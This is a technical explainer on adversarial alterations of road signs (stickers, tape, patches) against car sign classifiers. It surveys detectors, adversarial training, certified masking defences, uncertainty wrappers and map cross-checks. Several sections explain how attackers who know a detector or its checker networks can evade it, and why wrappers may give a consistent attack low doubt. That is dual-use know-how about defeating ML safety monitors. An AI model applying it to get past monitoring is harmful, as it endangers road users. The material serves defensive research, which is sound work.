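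A deliberate alteration doesn't need a computed pattern to lower a detector's confidence. D’Urso, Sakib and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Evaluation of Naturalistic Adversarial Patches for Camera-Based Traffic-Sign Detection*, put printed patches on a stop sign in front of a small model car and recorded the confidence score of its sign detector. Some patches were computed images designed to lower the score, and others were plain white or black squares. At 30 centimetres, where the score started at 0.78, the large computed patches lowered it by 0.32–0.36 and the large plain squares by 0.23–0.27. At 60 centimetres, the large black square lowered the score more than any of the computed patches did. At 90 centimetres, none of the patches had much effect.

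The car and the sign were stationary, and the team measured confidence rather than missed signs, but a good part of the effect evidently came from simply covering the sign. A detector trained to recognise computed patterns would probably miss a black square. Checking whether the answer is likely to be wrong, whatever the reason, would work better for a wrapper, but such a broad check will also raise more false alarms.

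### Ten altered signs in a million

Even an excellent detector produces mostly false alarms if altered signs are rare. Suppose a fleet of cars passes 1,000,000 signs, 10 of them altered, and the detector catches 99% of the altered signs and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the others. These figures are invented and generous to the detector.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered signs | 9.9 | 0.1 | 10 |
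| Unaltered signs | about 1,000 | about 998,990 | 999,990 |
| All signs | about 1,010 | about 998,990 | 1,000,000 |

About 10 of the roughly 1,010 alarms are real, or about 1%. Even a perfect catch rate would add only a tenth of a real alarm. The false-alarm rate matters far more, because there are so many unaltered signs. The false-alarm rate would have to fall from one in 1,000 to about one in 100,000 for half the alarms to be real.

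Some published detectors have done far worse than the invented one. On small colour photographs, Carlini and Wagner found that two of the detectors wrongly flagged 40% of ordinary images when set to catch 70% of adversarial ones. At those rates, a fleet would get about 400,000 false alarms and 7 correct ones.

An alarm from the better detector is still informative, because it raises the chance that a given sign was altered from one in 100,000 to about one in 100. That justifies a minor precaution, such as checking a map, but not an emergency stop. Some of the false alarms will come from signs so worn that the model misreads them, and the wrapper should reject those even though nobody attacked them.

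The share of real alarms depends on how common altered signs are, which nobody knows. If 1,000 of the million signs were altered, about half the alarms would be real. Requiring the detector to flag several images of the same sign before raising an alarm is of limited help, because the same graffiti appears in every image and can cause the same false alarm each time.

### Attackers who know the detector

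The 99% catch rate in the example is also based on the assumption that the attacker does nothing to avoid the detector. Carlini and Wagner tested each of the ten detectors against an attacker who did not know about it and against one who knew it completely. Where it was informative, they also tested an attacker who knew the type of detector but not its exact settings.

Six of the ten detectors were much less effective than their designers had believed, even against an attacker who did not know about them. The researchers had used a stronger standard attack than the designers had. All ten failed against an attacker with full knowledge of them. Five made the model no harder to fool, three made it only slightly harder, and two helped only with simple images such as handwritten digits.

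Testing a detector only against attackers who don't know about it can be misleading. Two of the detectors trained on adversarial images caught 98% and 98.5% of adversarial digits in such tests. An attacker who knew about them evaded both every time, and had to change the images only about 10% more on average than to fool an unprotected model. For colour photographs, the increase was less than 5%.

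The designers had found real differences between ordinary images and the adversarial ones they tested. But the differences were specific to particular attacks, and an attacker could produce adversarial images without them. A detector's catch rate therefore means little unless the testers have also run an adaptive test. Even a detector that passes an adaptive test may only have faced a weak attacker.

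These were digital attacks on small images, and a physical attacker has less control over what the camera records. An attacker may also not know exactly how a car's detector is set up, but the attacks Carlini and Wagner built on a substitute model with a similar detector still worked against the target model.

### Why detection is not much easier than classification

The ten failures could just mean that nobody had yet found the right thing to check. Tramèr (2021) gave a more general reason for doubt in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*. He proved that, given unlimited computing time, a system that can reject a strange image without working out what it shows can withstand changes at most twice as large as a system that must classify every image.

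The proof requires a measure of distance between images, such as the largest change to any pixel. A classifier that can also reject images is a robust detector at size ε if it classifies the unaltered image correctly and, for every version changed by up to ε, either rejects the image or still classifies it correctly. The first condition rules out a detector that is safe only because it rejects everything.

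Tramèr used such a detector to build an ordinary classifier, which never rejects anything. Suppose this classifier receives an image that an attacker has changed by up to ε/2. If the detector accepts the image, the classifier returns the detector's answer. Otherwise, the classifier searches the images within ε/2 of the one it received until the detector accepts one, and returns the detector's answer for that image.

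The search always succeeds, because the unaltered image lies within ε/2 and the detector accepts it. The answer is also always right, because any image the search can reach is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from the unaltered image, and within that distance the detector never accepts an image it misreads. A detector robust at size ε therefore yields a classifier robust at size ε/2. The same relationship holds for error-correcting codes, where a code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

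A car could not use this classifier, because the number of images within ε/2 is enormous and there is no efficient way to search them with a deep network. The proof is still useful for checking published claims, because researchers have studied robust classifiers longer and more strictly than detectors. If a detector's reported results imply a classifier far better than any known one, the results are probably wrong.

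Tramèr applied this check to 14 published detectors, and 12 failed it. One reported 75% accuracy on small colour photographs against changes of size 2.9, which implies a classifier with 75% accuracy at size 1.45. The best classifier known reached 30% at that size. Another detector was claimed to withstand changes larger than the average distance between a handwritten digit and the nearest image of a different digit, so an attacker could have turned one digit into another. Most of the 14 teams had not run adaptive tests.

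The argument does not show that robust detectors are impossible. Human vision suggests that robust classifiers can exist, and a breakthrough in either robust classification or robust detection would carry over to the other. The argument also leaves open the possibility that slow classifiers are much more robust than fast ones, in which case the 12 detectors could be as good as reported. Based on the available evidence rather than the proof, Tramèr thinks this is unlikely, because a shortage of training data seems to be what limits robustness, and the slow classifier needs no more data than the detector.

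For road signs, the proof's largest gap is that it does not cover stickers. Researchers usually measure a sticker by the number of adjoining pixels it covers, and these sizes do not add up as distances do. Two small stickers at opposite edges of a sign are not equivalent to one sticker of twice the size, so the step from ε/2 + ε/2 to ε fails. The comparison with known classifiers also does not apply to a wrapper that uses a map or another sensor, because those classifiers had only the image.

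### Training on adversarial inputs

If detection is nearly as hard as classification, designers may do just as well by improving the classifier. One way to do this is adversarial training, in which they generate altered images during training and teach the model to label them correctly. Tramèr says that, among defences without a formal proof, only this one has held up over time.

Its protection shrinks quickly as the changes grow. Each colour value in an image runs from 0 to 255. When an attacker could change every value by up to 2 steps, the best model in Tramèr's comparison classified 85% of small colour photographs correctly. The figure fell to 79% at 4 steps, 59% at 10 and 44% at 13. On the harder ImageNet photographs, which have 1,000 classes, adversarially trained models classified 55% correctly at 1 step and 5% at 13. These results date from 2021 or earlier, and current models may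 do better.

The designer also has to choose in advance the kind and size of change to train against. A strip of tape changes a few pixels a lot, while the attacks behind these figures change every pixel slightly. Training against one kind of change does not guarantee protection against another, and can even reduce it. *PBCAT* (patch-based composite adversarial training), a method from 2025, is designed to defend object detectors against physical attacks.

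Another option is to repair the image before the model processes it. *DisPatch* (2025) uses a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to replace adversarial patches with harmless content. The replaced areas may still look odd to a person, but they no longer fool the object detector. The evaluation included adaptive attacks but used pictures of people, not road signs. As with adversarial training, good test results don't guarantee that the method will withstand new attacks.

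### How covering parts of a sign can give a proof

Certified defences provide a guarantee of this kind for a limited class of attacks. The best-known one for patches is *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021), which works with any image classifier. It assumes that the attacker has full control of one square patch, which may be anywhere in the image, and cannot change anything outside it.

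The defence covers parts of the image with blank squares called masks. The masks overlap so that at least one of them hides the whole patch, wherever it is. For example, if the patch is at most 5 pixels wide and the masks start every 5 pixels, each mask has to be 9 pixels wide. A typical setup has 36 masks in a six-by-six grid.

1. It runs the classifier on 36 copies of the image, each with a different mask. If all the answers agree, it outputs that answer.
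2. If they disagree, it takes each copy that gave a minority answer and adds every possible second mask. If the answer stays the same every time, the defence outputs it. Otherwise it discards that answer.
3. If no minority answer survives, it outputs the majority answer.

The guarantee holds for a sign if, before anyone adds a patch, the classifier reads it correctly under every possible pair of masks. With 36 masks, there are 666 pairs, including those in which both masks are in the same place.

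The 36 copies cannot all agree on a wrong answer, because one mask hides the patch and that copy gets the right answer. The defence never outputs a wrong minority answer in step 2, because one of the second masks hides the patch and changes the answer. If the majority is wrong, the right answer is in the minority and comes from a copy with the patch already hidden. No second mask can change that answer, so the defence outputs it in step 2. As long as the patch is within the assumed limits, the result is therefore correct whatever the patch looks like and however much the attacker knows, so an adaptive test is unnecessary.

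Certified accuracy is the share of test images that meet the condition. On ImageNet photographs, PatchCleanser's certified accuracy was 62.1% for a patch covering 2% of the image. Its accuracy on unaltered images was 83.9%, within a percentage point of the same model without the defence. Images that fail the condition may still withstand an attack, but this is not guaranteed.

Minority Reports, which uses masks only to detect patches, certified up to 74.3% of the images in the same setting, with some loss of accuracy on unaltered ones. Its guarantee is weaker because an attacker can make it reject every image. Rejecting an image of a stop sign would give the attacker much of what a hiding attack achieves, although the wrapper would at least detect that something was wrong.

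### Patch size, patch number and computing time

The guarantee weakens quickly as the assumed attack becomes more general. Xiang and colleagues certified 68.2% of a sample of ImageNet photographs against a square patch covering 1% of the image, but only 49.8% against any rectangle of that area. They certified 45.8% against two squares of 1% each, compared with 63.2% against one square of 2%. If the real patch is larger than the designer assumed, there may be no mask that hides all of it, and the proof no longer applies.

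The defence is also slow because it runs the classifier many times. The most accurate version took 672 milliseconds per image, and a car at 25 mph travels about 7.5 metres in that time. A faster version with fewer, larger masks took 79 milliseconds, but its certified accuracy was only 44.3%. Xiang and colleagues suggest checking only some video frames or running the masked copies in parallel. Faster hardware would also help.

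Road signs are harder to certify than ordinary photographs. A dog is still recognisable with part of its body covered, but a mask can hide all the digits that distinguish a 30 km/h limit from an 80 km/h one. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (Saxena, Verma and colleagues, 2026) applied PatchCleanser to two normally trained classifiers for German signs and could certify only 1.7% and 4.8% of the test images. With the weaker classifier, it could certify none of 651 speed-limit signs.

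They then trained the same classifiers on images covered by pairs of the defence's own masks, which raised certified accuracy to 53.5% and 60.0%. For the better classifier, accuracy on unaltered signs with the defence running fell from 96.1% to 93.7%. When the team added actual adversarial patches, the defended classifier was right 85.7% of the time. With normal training it was right 74.6% of the time, slightly worse than with no defence.

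This November 2026 result is the most relevant to sign reading, but it leaves 40% of signs without a guarantee. The guarantee applies only to a single square patch covering at most 2.4% of the image. Saxena and colleagues used 2,000 test images, trained each model once and added all the patches digitally. They designed the patches to fool the undefended classifier, so an adaptive test might lower the 85.7% but could not lower the guaranteed 60.0%.

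*CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports a higher figure for ordinary photographs, 75.5% on ImageNet against a patch covering 2% of the image. It uses a single round of masking, which needs far fewer runs of the classifier. Its theorems prove that enough masks will cover the patch, but not that the final vote always picks the right answer, since the attacker may control the answers for copies in which the patch is still visible. Until someone proves that too, the 75.5% is weaker evidence than PatchCleanser's 62.1%.

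PatchCleanser's certificate applies only to test images whose correct label and unaltered appearance are known. On the road, the wrapper has neither. It could check whether the answer stays the same under every pair of masks, but an image with a successful adversarial patch always fails this check, because hiding the patch changes the answer.

*MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) solved this problem by using up to four masks at once. It can certify an image that may already contain a patch. On ImageNet photographs with patches 16 pixels wide, about 0.5% of the image, it returned the right label with a certificate for 35.1% of the images that had fooled the model. PatchCURE, a faster successor to PatchCleanser, could certify none of them.

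This kind of certificate suits a wrapper, which can accept certified answers and treat the rest with caution. But it only confirms that a patch has not changed the answer, and the model may still have misread the sign. Certifying the 50,000 images of ImageNet's validation set took 34 hours on one graphics card, or about 2.4 seconds per image. Zhou and colleagues also found that neither PatchCURE nor another leading method could certify anything against two patches 48 pixels wide, each covering less than 5% of the image.

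Most of this work concerns classifiers that give each image one label, but a car's camera records a whole street. *PatchDEMUX* (Jacob and Xiang, 2025) extended the guarantee to images with several labels by treating each label as a separate yes-or-no question.

Few attacks on the threat list fit the assumption of one small patch. Eykholt's best-known experiment used several separate stickers, and the team's later poster covered the entire sign. A phantom, or a poster that a car mistakes for a sign, has no genuine sign underneath, so the masks have no correct reading to recover. McAfee's single strip of tape comes closest to fitting the assumption, if the designer chose masks large enough to hide it.

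## Estimating doubt and rejecting outputs

Fog, a dirty lens, an unfamiliar sign and a strip of tape can all make a car read the wrong speed limit. An uncertainty wrapper could in principle handle them all with a single estimate of the probability of error, without a separate detector for tampering. Researchers at Fraunhofer IESE and at the University of Florence have each published such a wrapper. Both wrappers can remove many accidental errors, but they are much weaker against a deliberately altered sign because of how they estimate the probability of error.

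### Why the estimate comes from outside the model

Many models estimate how likely their own outputs are to be wrong. Kläs objects that the information needed to read a sign differs from the information needed to judge the reading. A rain sensor can't help a model tell a 30 speed limit from an 80, for example, but it can help predict how often the model will confuse them. He also warns that a model that learns to estimate its own errors from its training data may be overconfident on new data. A separate component can make the estimate using the rain sensor, the time of day and the car's position, and engineers can calibrate it on images that weren't used to train the model.

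*Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain* (Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues, 2023) compares the Fraunhofer wrapper with conformal prediction, another method that works from outside the model. Conformal prediction returns a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. For a blurred sign, the set might be "30 or 80". The Fraunhofer wrapper keeps the model's single answer and adds a probability that it is wrong, which suits planning software that needs one speed limit or none.

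### How the Fraunhofer wrapper gets its numbers

The wrapper handles each of Kläs's three causes of error differently. Engineers use ordinary tests to measure errors that come from the model's own limits (model fit). For poor input quality, they sort situations into groups with similar error rates. They check separately whether the car is still within its operating conditions. *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* (Gerber, Jöckel and Kläs, 2022) describes how the parts fit together. Handling input quality takes four steps.

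1. Engineers list the factors that could make a sign harder to read, such as rain, darkness or dirt on the lens, and choose a way to measure each one. Rain, for example, could come from a rain sensor or from a small network that recognises rain in the image.
2. They run the perception model on many labelled images, recording the factors and whether the answer was right. A program uses these records to build a decision tree. Each branch of the tree splits the images by one factor, such as heavy rain or no heavy rain, to separate situations with many errors from those with few.
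3. They sort a fresh set of images with the finished tree and count the errors in each final group. This set has to be representative of the operating conditions.
4. They convert each count into an upper bound on the group's true error rate, at a confidence level chosen in advance.

On the road, the wrapper measures the factors, finds the group they belong to and reports that group's bound as the uncertainty estimate.

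The bound is higher than the error rate in the calibration images, because a small sample can contain unusually few errors by chance. If the model misread 10 of the 1,000 calibration images in a group, the observed error rate is 1%, but the upper bound at 99.9% confidence is about 2.4%. With 100 errors in 10,000 images, the observed rate is still 1%, but the bound falls below 1.4%. If a group has no errors, the bound is the value p for which (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.001, where n is the number of images. For 200 images, that gives 3.4%. A wrapper can therefore obtain a very low bound only for common situations, because rare ones provide too few images.

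An expert can read the tree and object if a branch makes no sense, which is harder with a neural network. But the tree's estimate can jump sharply at each branch. Gerber and colleagues describe a pedestrian whose distance changes from 14.9 to 15.1 metres, which could move the image into a group with a very different estimate. They tried five alternatives on simulated street scenes, all of which softened the jumps but were harder to interpret and took longer to run. Random forests, which average many trees, looked the most promising for accuracy.

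The choice of factors matters as much as the tree. In a study of blood samples from 100 donors, Jöckel and colleagues got better estimates when the wrapper also used the model's answer as a factor, because a model can be more reliable for some answers than for others. A sign wrapper could assign more doubt to "speed limit 80" than to "stop" if the calibration images supported it.

In *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components*, Vardal, Hawkins and colleagues (2024) avoid measuring the factors one by one. They add haze and blur to German sign images at various strengths and in every combination, and measure the sign classifier's accuracy on each degraded set. They then assign each set a safety level based on that accuracy. Accuracy above 90% might count as normal operation, and accuracy below 20% as grounds for an emergency stop. A second model, the monitor, is trained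 to recognise the safety level from the image alone, without having to identify whether rain or grease caused the blur. But since every image in a set has the same label, the monitor learns to classify viewing conditions rather than individual signs, so it would probably classify a taped sign on a clear day as normal operation.

### When the car leaves its operating conditions

A group's bound applies only to situations like those in the calibration images. The wrapper therefore also estimates the probability that the car is somewhere else, for instance by checking from its GPS position whether it is still in Germany. Outside its operating conditions, the model might do well or badly, and nobody can test it on a representative sample of everything it was not built for. Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases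 to Argue Safety*, therefore assume the worst, that it always fails there. If u is the bound for normal conditions and q the probability of being outside them, the combined bound is

u × (1 − q) + q.

With u at 0.72% and q at 1%, the result is about 1.7%, and more than half of it comes from q. Even a system that reads signs well is not very reliable when its location estimate is poor.

The same paper illustrates the safety argument with a component that decides whether each image contains a stop sign. The target is to miss fewer than 0.2% of stop signs without a warning, at 99.99% confidence. In a test with 100,000 images, that allows fewer than 149 misses, since 200 would leave no margin for chance. If the car is outside its operating conditions 0.05% of the time, the bound from testing has to fall from 0.2% to 0.15%. A wrapper makes up for this by flagging some of the misses. If it flags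 85 of about 200, the engineers can count on a detection rate of about 30%, and the bound from testing may rise to 0.21%.

Errors in the test labels can undo much of this gain. If 0.1% of the labels are wrong, the number of misses in the basic test must stay below 64 instead of 149, because the engineers have to assume that every wrong label hides a miss.

#### SafeML as a monitor

SafeML, which compares batches of recent inputs with the training data, can serve as the wrapper's check on operating conditions. It builds a curve for each set of data showing the share of samples at or below each value. If many recent images are darker than the training images, their brightness curve rises sooner. SafeML offers several measures of the distance between the curves. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance is the largest vertical gap, and the Wasserstein distance, for a single feature, is the area between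 them.

The designer then has to decide how large a distance is too large. In *Keep your Distance*, Farhad, Sorokos and colleagues (2022) base the first threshold on how far misclassified test images are from a sample of the training data. In a driving simulation, inputs that the model got wrong were farther from the training data than those it got right. Their sign classifier was 99.73% accurate, which left too few errors to test the monitor, so they excluded one type of sign from training. Accuracy fell to 97.5%. The sign experiment therefore largely tested the monitor on an unfamiliar type of sign, which is a different problem from misreading a familiar one.

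*Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues, 2025) connects SafeML to a larger safety model for a simulated convoy of cars. The model combines the sign classifier's output and SafeML's result with speed, distance and sensor quality, and selects one of six states, from "fully safe" to "critical ML failure". The paper lists adversarial input as a possible cause of critical ML failure. Its flagging rule is inconsistent. The formula flags an image when any one of its three colour channels differs significantly from the training data, but a sentence below it requires all three to differ. The second version would flag far fewer images, so anyone who reuses the method should check the rule first.

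Distances of this kind depend on the overall mix of pixel values. A short strip of tape changes that mix only slightly, perhaps less than a passing shadow does, so there is little reason to expect SafeML to detect it.

Kläs and colleagues see a more basic problem with such monitors. Engineers cannot justify a figure for how many abnormal inputs a monitor will catch, because there is no representative collection of those inputs. They can measure only how often it raises false alarms, because they have plenty of images from normal conditions. Kläs and colleagues still recommend using these monitors as a last line of defence, but leaving them out of the numerical safety argument. A GPS check is different, because fleet data can show how often cars cross a border. The objection seems to apply equally to attacks, since there is no representative collection of those either.

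### A test on 1,307 series of sign images

The 2023 study by Groß and colleagues is the most detailed test of the Fraunhofer wrapper on signs. They randomly divided the German benchmark's 1,307 image series, one for each physical sign, into 522 for training, 392 for calibration and 392 for testing.

The benchmark does not record the weather, so the researchers simulated it. They added nine kinds of degradation to the images: rain, darkness, haze, natural backlight, artificial backlight, dirt on the sign, dirt on the lens, a steamed-up lens and motion blur. To make the combinations realistic, they drew them from 2.7 million situations generated from German weather records and street locations. Each calibration and test series appeared in 28 such situations. They then took ten consecutive images from every series, starting at a random point.

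The classifier misread 7.89% of single images. When the software took a majority vote over all the images of a sign so far, the error rate fell to 5.57% on average, and to 3.69% at the tenth image. Part of the improvement at the tenth image came from the sign growing larger in the image as the car approached, which reduces the classifier's errors even without voting. Still, from the third image onwards the vote was more accurate than the single-image answers, and it was still improving at the tenth image.

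The wrapper in this study also used four factors from the series itself:

- the share of answers so far that agree with the vote
- the number of images so far
- the number of different answers the classifier has given
- the total certainty of the answers that agree with the vote

The first and last of these were enough for the best result. With all four, the wrapper could guarantee an error rate of at most 0.72% for 65.9% of cases, at 99.9% confidence. The lowest error estimate from a wrapper that assessed each image separately was more than twice as high and applied to only about half as many cases.

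These figures are impressive for a classifier that gets one image in thirteen wrong, but they have limits even without an attacker. Groß and colleagues left out the check on operating conditions, as Jöckel and colleagues did in the medical study, so the 0.72% applies only when the car is where it is meant to operate. The degradations were artificial, and the roughly 110,000 calibration images came from only 392 original series. A standard calculation of the bound treats each image as an independent trial, but ten views of one sign in the same rain are hardly independent. If the researchers calculated the bound this way, the true confidence is below 99.9%. However, the wrapper showed no measurable overconfidence on the test series, which came from other signs.

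### Combining doubt over several images

A car that has photographed a sign ten times has ten answers and ten uncertainty estimates. Majority voting combines the answers, but the software still needs one uncertainty estimate for the combined answer. Groß and colleagues compared four ways of getting it. Three are simple formulas: multiply the estimates, take the lowest, or take the highest. The fourth is the learned method described above, a decision tree that uses the factors from the series and that engineers calibrate on whole series.

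The methods were scored on Brier score and overconfidence. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the estimated probability of an error and the outcome (1 for an error, 0 for a correct answer), so lower is better. Overconfidence is the part of the miscalibration that comes from underestimating the probability of an error, which is the dangerous direction.

| Method | Result for estimates of 10%, 5% and 20% | Brier score | Overconfidence |
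|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.1% | 0.0490 | 0.0056 |
| Minimum | 5% | 0.0481 | 0.00018 |
| Maximum | 20% | 0.0588 | 0.0000005 |
| Learned | Depends on the calibrated group | 0.0356 | 0 |

Multiplying the doubts assumes that the errors are independent. Ten images with 10% doubt each would then give a combined doubt of one in ten billion. But mud that covers part of a digit in one image covers the same part in the next, so a classifier that misread the first image will probably misread the second. If the errors always occur together, ten images provide no more information than one, and the doubt should stay at 10%.

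The product has a second flaw, which would remain even if the errors were independent. It gives the probability that all the answers are wrong, but a majority vote can fail when only some of them are. With three independent images at 10% doubt each, the product is 0.1%, but at least two of the three answers are wrong in 2.8% of cases.

Taking the minimum avoids the assumption of independence, but it favours estimates that happen to be too low. Taking the maximum is very safe but not very useful, because one poor image taken from far away can make the estimate for the whole series too high. The maximum's Brier score is worse than 0.0526, the score for always predicting the average error rate of 5.57%.

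The learned method does better because it makes no assumption about how errors are related. If dirt sometimes causes ten identical wrong answers in a row, the calibration data also contains such runs, and they raise the bound for the group in which all ten answers agree. This works for any cause of repeated errors that is as common on the road as in the calibration data.

### SPROUT and its panel of other networks

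The Florence wrapper is called SPROUT, short for "Safety wraPper thROugh ensembles of UncertainTy measures". A small second model, the adjudicator, uses several uncertainty measures to accept or reject the answer. SPROUT needs no rain sensor or list of weather factors. Zoppi and colleagues combined several measures because any single measure may miss many errors or reject too many answers.

Khokhar and colleagues describe nine measures in the 2026 version. Some suit tables of data better than images. One, for instance, treats every input value as independent of the others, which is plainly false for neighbouring pixels. For images, SPROUT uses five:

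- **Top score.** One minus the highest score. If the classifier gives "speed limit 25" a score of 0.90, the measure is 0.10.
- **Entropy.** A measure of how evenly the scores are spread, −Σ p log p, scaled so that equal scores for all classes give 1. Scores of 0.90, 0.06, 0.03 and 0.01 give about 0.30.
- **One checker.** Whether a second network agrees with the answer, taking into account how evenly its own scores are spread.
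- **Several checkers.** The average of the same measure over five other networks.
- **Reconstruction.** How badly a network that compresses and rebuilds images reproduces this one. A poor copy suggests an unfamiliar image.

To train the adjudicator, the researchers ran six networks on three collections of images and recorded, for each image, the five measures and whether the network's answer was wrong. They tested it on a fourth collection, then repeated the process until each collection had served as the test once. Because the adjudicator receives only the measures, not the image, a designer can reuse it with a new classifier or a new set of images.

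The results varied widely between image collections. For AlexNet on photographs of food, the wrapper reduced the error rate from 16.69% to a residual 3.28%, catching about four errors in five. It caught almost all errors on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, with fairly few rejections, but only a small share of errors on flowers and facial expressions. Because the results varied so much and none of the collections contained road signs, it is hard to predict how well the wrapper would work with a sign classifier.

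Agreement among the five other networks was by far the most important measure, with 48% of the total weight in the adjudicator. The top score had 18% and reconstruction only 9%. The checkers also take time to run, so image classification took roughly five times as long with SPROUT as with the classifier alone. Khokhar and colleagues suggest that a system with tight deadlines could use only the faster measures, though it would catch fewer errors.

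### Counting rejections and residual errors

A wrapper can reach a residual error of zero by rejecting everything, so a designer needs to know what it rejects as well as what it lets through. Khokhar and colleagues set out the necessary quantities. Let A be the classifier's accuracy and E = 1 − A its error rate. The wrapper rejects some correct answers, a share C of all cases, and some wrong ones, a share W of all cases. Then:

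- rejection rate = C + W
- accuracy with the wrapper = A − C
- residual error = E − W
- share of passed outputs that are wrong = (E − W) / (1 − C − W)

Suppose a sign classifier labels 95 of every 100 signs correctly and 5 incorrectly. Its wrapper rejects 4 of the 5 incorrect labels and 3 of the 95 correct ones.

| | Passed | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 92% | 3% | 95% |
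| Wrong answers | 1% | 4% | 5% |
| All answers | 93% | 7% | 100% |

The residual error is 1% and the rejection rate is 7%. The planning software receives an answer in 93% of cases, and about 1.1% of those answers are wrong (1 divided by 93). The wrapper catches 80% of the errors, and 57% of the answers it rejects are wrong. If it rejected 7% of the answers at random, 5% of the remaining answers would still be wrong.

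The last two figures in the list of formulas are easy to confuse. Residual error is a share of all cases, including the rejected ones, while the other figure covers only the answers the car may act on. They are close in this example but differ more as the rejection rate grows. If a wrapper rejects nine answers in ten, and one in ten of the answers it passes is wrong, its residual error is only 1%.

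The same arithmetic applies to the Fraunhofer guarantee. Suppose a wrapper passed only the 65.9% of cases with an error bound of 0.72%. If the bound holds, the residual error is at most 0.47% of all cases, down from 5.57% with voting alone. But the wrapper would reject the other 34.1% of cases, including correct answers that make up about 29% of all cases. These rejections matter less if better images follow. Where the car has only one or two usable images, the designer would have to accept a looser bound or more missing answers.

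Ideally, a wrapper rejects only the classifier's errors. SPROUT came close with a simple network intrusion classifier that was wrong in 22.63% of cases. It rejected 22.64% of the outputs, and no errors remained among those it accepted. Removing every error meant rejecting at least as many outputs as the classifier got wrong, so a wrapper is no substitute for a better model.

### Why an altered sign can get the lowest doubt

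The Fraunhofer bound describes an average over situations like those in the calibration images. An attacker chooses the sign, the sticker and its position to cause errors, whereas rain causes them only by chance. Suppose a million signs are all in a group with a 0.72% bound, and someone alters ten of them so that the model always misreads them. The group's error rate rises by at most 0.001 percentage points. The guarantee can still hold for the fleet, but it is no use at those ten signs, where every passing car may make the same mistake.

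On a dry, bright day, the wrapper will probably classify a taped sign as an easy case. It might instead register the tape as dirt, which the study included, but it would then apply an error rate calculated from accidental dirt. The sticker tests by Bayzidi and colleagues showed that such a rate can be far too low for a deliberate alteration.

Checking more frames does not help much either, because an altered sign is altered in every frame. If the model reads "speed limit 45" on a stop sign ten times in a row, the vote is unanimous, the series contains only one answer and the total certainty is high. In the 2023 study, these were the characteristics of a reliable reading, so the learned method would tend to give a consistent attack one of its lowest estimates of doubt. The method accounts for repeated errors from dirt and fog because its calibration data included them, but that data included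 no attacks.

Some attacks work only in some frames, as the stickers Eykholt's team used to hide signs did outdoors. If an attack meant to cause a misreading were that unreliable, the answers would conflict between frames, the estimated doubt would rise, and the wrapper might reject the result. A wrapper that follows the sign over time therefore offers some protection, mostly against poorly made attacks.

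SPROUT's protection depends mainly on whether the attack also fools the other networks. If they still classify the sign as "stop", their disagreement gives the adjudicator a strong reason to reject the output. But their agreement on the wrong answer lowers the estimated doubt if the attack transfers. This protection is hard to predict because transfer varies so much between attacks. An attacker who knows which networks act as checkers could also design the alteration to fool all of them, so SPROUT would need an adaptive test.

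Apparently nobody has published a test of the Fraunhofer wrapper on adversarial inputs, or of SafeML on altered road signs. Khokhar and colleagues used no adversarial inputs in their image experiments. Some of their other data came from network attacks and faked biometric readings, but the classifier's task there was to recognise the attack, and nobody had designed the data to get past the wrapper. For now, a designer should give these wrappers no credit against attacks in risk calculations, however good their figures for rain and dirt.

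The closest evidence concerns uncertainty estimates in general. *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (2024) distinguishes attacks that lower the estimate, so that the system accepts an answer a person should have checked, from attacks that raise it until the system rejects so much that it becomes useless. In tests with CIFAR-10 and ImageNet photographs, adversarially trained models also gave more trustworthy uncertainty estimates under common attacks, without a separate defence. This would help SPROUT, which relies on the scores of the classifier and its checkers. The basic Fraunhofer wrapper would benefit only from the model's lower error rate, because its estimate is based on rain, light and dirt and stays the same when the model is fooled.

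## Checking a sign against other evidence

A strip of tape on a speed-limit sign affects every image a camera takes of it, but it doesn't change the car's stored map, the houses along the road or the speed of other traffic. A wrapper can check the camera's reading against these sources. But they can also be wrong, and researchers have found ways to attack several of them.

### Maps and position

*Digital Map Quality Assessment Framework for In-Vehicle Intelligent Speed Assistance (ISA) Systems* (van der Laan, de Laine and Leonard, 2025), an industry guideline, describes car maps as a set of layers, one of which holds traffic signs. A map of speed limits can expose a large misreading, such as 35 read as 85, whatever caused it. A map of sign positions can also expose a hidden stop sign or an invented one.

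Maps also supply speed limits that a camera cannot read because no sign shows them. Sensors and Systems cites a figure from the map company HERE that more than 60% of European speed limits follow from local road rules and do not appear on a sign. HERE sells this data and so has an interest in a high figure, but even a much lower one would leave a camera-only system with large gaps.

A map doesn't show changes made since its last update, including new limits and most roadworks. Rejecting every reading that conflicts with the map would therefore make a wrapper reject many of the most important signs, since a temporary limit usually protects workers or warns of a changed road layout.

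The map also helps only if the car knows which road it is on. A satellite position that is wrong by several metres can make a car on a motorway appear to be on the service road beside it, so the map supplies the service road's speed limit. An attacker can cause such errors by sending false satellite signals. These can lead to severe navigation errors, according to *SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026), a review of 48 studies of attacks on the perception systems of automated cars. The car's motion sensors provide some protection, because they would show no movement to match a sudden jump in position. They are less useful against a slow drift, since their own errors also build up over time.

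### Road type and other traffic

The simplest check is for the wrapper to discard any speed limit that isn't legal in the country, which requires no map of individual roads. A stricter version also considers the type of road, which the car can judge from houses, driveways, junctions and the number of lanes. This rules out 85 mph on a residential street even if the map is old, but it can't determine whether the limit there is 25 or 35 mph. It can also fail where the type of road changes, such as where a fast rural road enters a village.

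Other traffic gives a rough idea of the limit. If the cars ahead are doing 30 mph, a reading of 85 is suspicious, and so is a reading of 15 on a motorway where everyone is doing 70. The check is useless on an empty road and weak in a traffic jam or where most drivers exceed the limit, as they do on many roads. If the other cars have the same sign-reading system, several of them could also brake for the same false sign and seem to confirm it.

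### Lidar, radar and a second model

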